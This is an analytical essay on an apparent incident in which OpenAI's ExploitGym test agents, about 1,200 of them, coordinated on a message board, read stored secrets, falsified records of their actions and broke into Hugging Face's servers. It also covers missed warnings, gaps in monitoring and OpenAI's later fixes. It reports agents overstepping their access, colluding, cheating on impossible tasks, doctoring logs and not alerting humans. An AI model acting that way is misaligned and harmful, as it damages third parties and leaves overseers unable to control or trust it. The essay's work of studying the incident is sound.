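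On 19 July, even the response that worked was slow. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, at about 14:43, agents inside OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the Hugging Face attack, so what led it to the attack was a second break-in, on its own network. (Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI in its investigation, so it might have made the connection anyway.)

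### Who was surprised, and by what

For OpenAI, this was mainly a "not prepared for" surprise. The company had built its test environment to prevent unauthorised network activity, so it had described that danger, and it had taken part in METR's assessment. But it had not extended its reasoning monitors to these tests, and it was still building a tool to stop a whole class of evaluations quickly. The June decision also partly resembles a dismissed warning. OpenAI may well not have listed cooperation between separate agents on this scale as a risk, but it did not need to have imagined this to stop the test.

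**Hugging Face** is harder to classify. It processes files from strangers, so it had probably considered an attack through a malicious file. It locked the agents out within about two days after they first got into its servers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, before OpenAI came forward, the company had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes its chief executive, Clément Delangue, calling the attack "an unprecedented event". My best classification for the source of the attack, a respected company's safety test, is "not described", but only Hugging Face's records from before July could confirm it.

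OpenAI might have been able to warn Hugging Face before the July attack. On 26 May, other OpenAI agents used exposed credentials to create material on the platform. OpenAI may not have known about this at the time, but its staff noticed unauthorised internet access at around the same date, and investigating that might have led them to the activity on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack.

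The **outside assessors** had described the general danger but were still surprised by its form. Wijk and Cotra led the May report, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things Cotra got wrong when the investigation began, even though she already knew the attack had happened. She expected a few agents rather than 1,200, thought that reports of the agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and assumed they wanted answer keys. She did not expect them to sacrifice their own chances for the group or to go to such lengths to falsify records of their actions.

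Cotra now feels that the incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. There is no scale for checking that percentage. Her list of mistakes is better evidence because it shows how much a good general description can leave out.

### An attack that nobody ordered

No person wanted the attack, but the agents chose it as a means to an end, so it is a clear case of agent-caused harm. A failure rate describes it badly. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, since the investigators say only "tens of thousands". The share that attacked Hugging Face then depends on which agents one counts:

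| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched | about 2% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 58% |
| Agents still active that had used it for at least four hours beforehand | over 90% |

The formula for how small chances add up over many uses assumes that each use is independent. These agents shared tools and persuaded each other. One agent summed up its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Testing one agent at a time would therefore have missed most of the danger.

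The agents don't fit the description of outside attackers well either. They had no quarrel with Hugging Face. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the group for permission. Another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping), and the first agent dropped the idea. A few agents refused to join the attack. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

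The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face, because locking out an intruder works whatever the intruder wants. It matters much more to OpenAI, which sets the tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible might therefore prevent more trouble than adding another barrier.

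OpenAI's own scores may also have been a sign of cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or at least 269, cannot be solved in the intended way. If they are right, OpenAI's models had already produced correct answers to at least 71 of these. Comparing its scores with the estimate before July would have given OpenAI a reason to look for cheating.

The attack was also not simply an accident from management's point of view. OpenAI had knowingly reduced the agents' safeguards, and on 27 June its on-call staff saw part of the resulting danger and let the test run. Whether the company knowingly accepted that risk depends on whether those staff had the authority to accept it on the company's behalf, and on how much they understood.

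### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, on 25 July, all work with the research model behind most of the attack. It also removed the shared service from the test environment. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter had asked why the tests were not on a machine with "genuinely no internet access". OpenAI says some tasks required installing software or browsing. Isolating the tests would therefore have had a real drawback, but OpenAI cut these connections quickly in July, which suggests that it could have restricted the riskiest tests earlier.

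OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also writing clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The 30-minute rule for serious alerts would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

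OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards during training for getting round broken tools or copying hidden answers, and that such behaviour had become more common. It is now also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

OpenAI also reports that the instructions and controls it uses in its products can cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers. A single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the servers, so seven agents might still have started the attack, though with far less help.

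### What outsiders have not checked

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI did not ask them to judge its safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned fixes. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

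Wijk and colleagues acknowledged other limits. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and it made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified in small tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that no unexplained removal was important to their conclusions.

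METR thinks a full investigation should examine which training produced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would fix it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) say that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators to get the kind of access that the US agency investigating air crashes has, by law if necessary.

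State investigations may reveal more about the incident. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over it, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported.

Even specialists who had studied the danger did not expect anything like 1,200 agents working together, which gives OpenAI a good defence against the criticism that it should have predicted the attack in detail. That defence is much weaker for its decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after it found that someone had taken over one of its own services.
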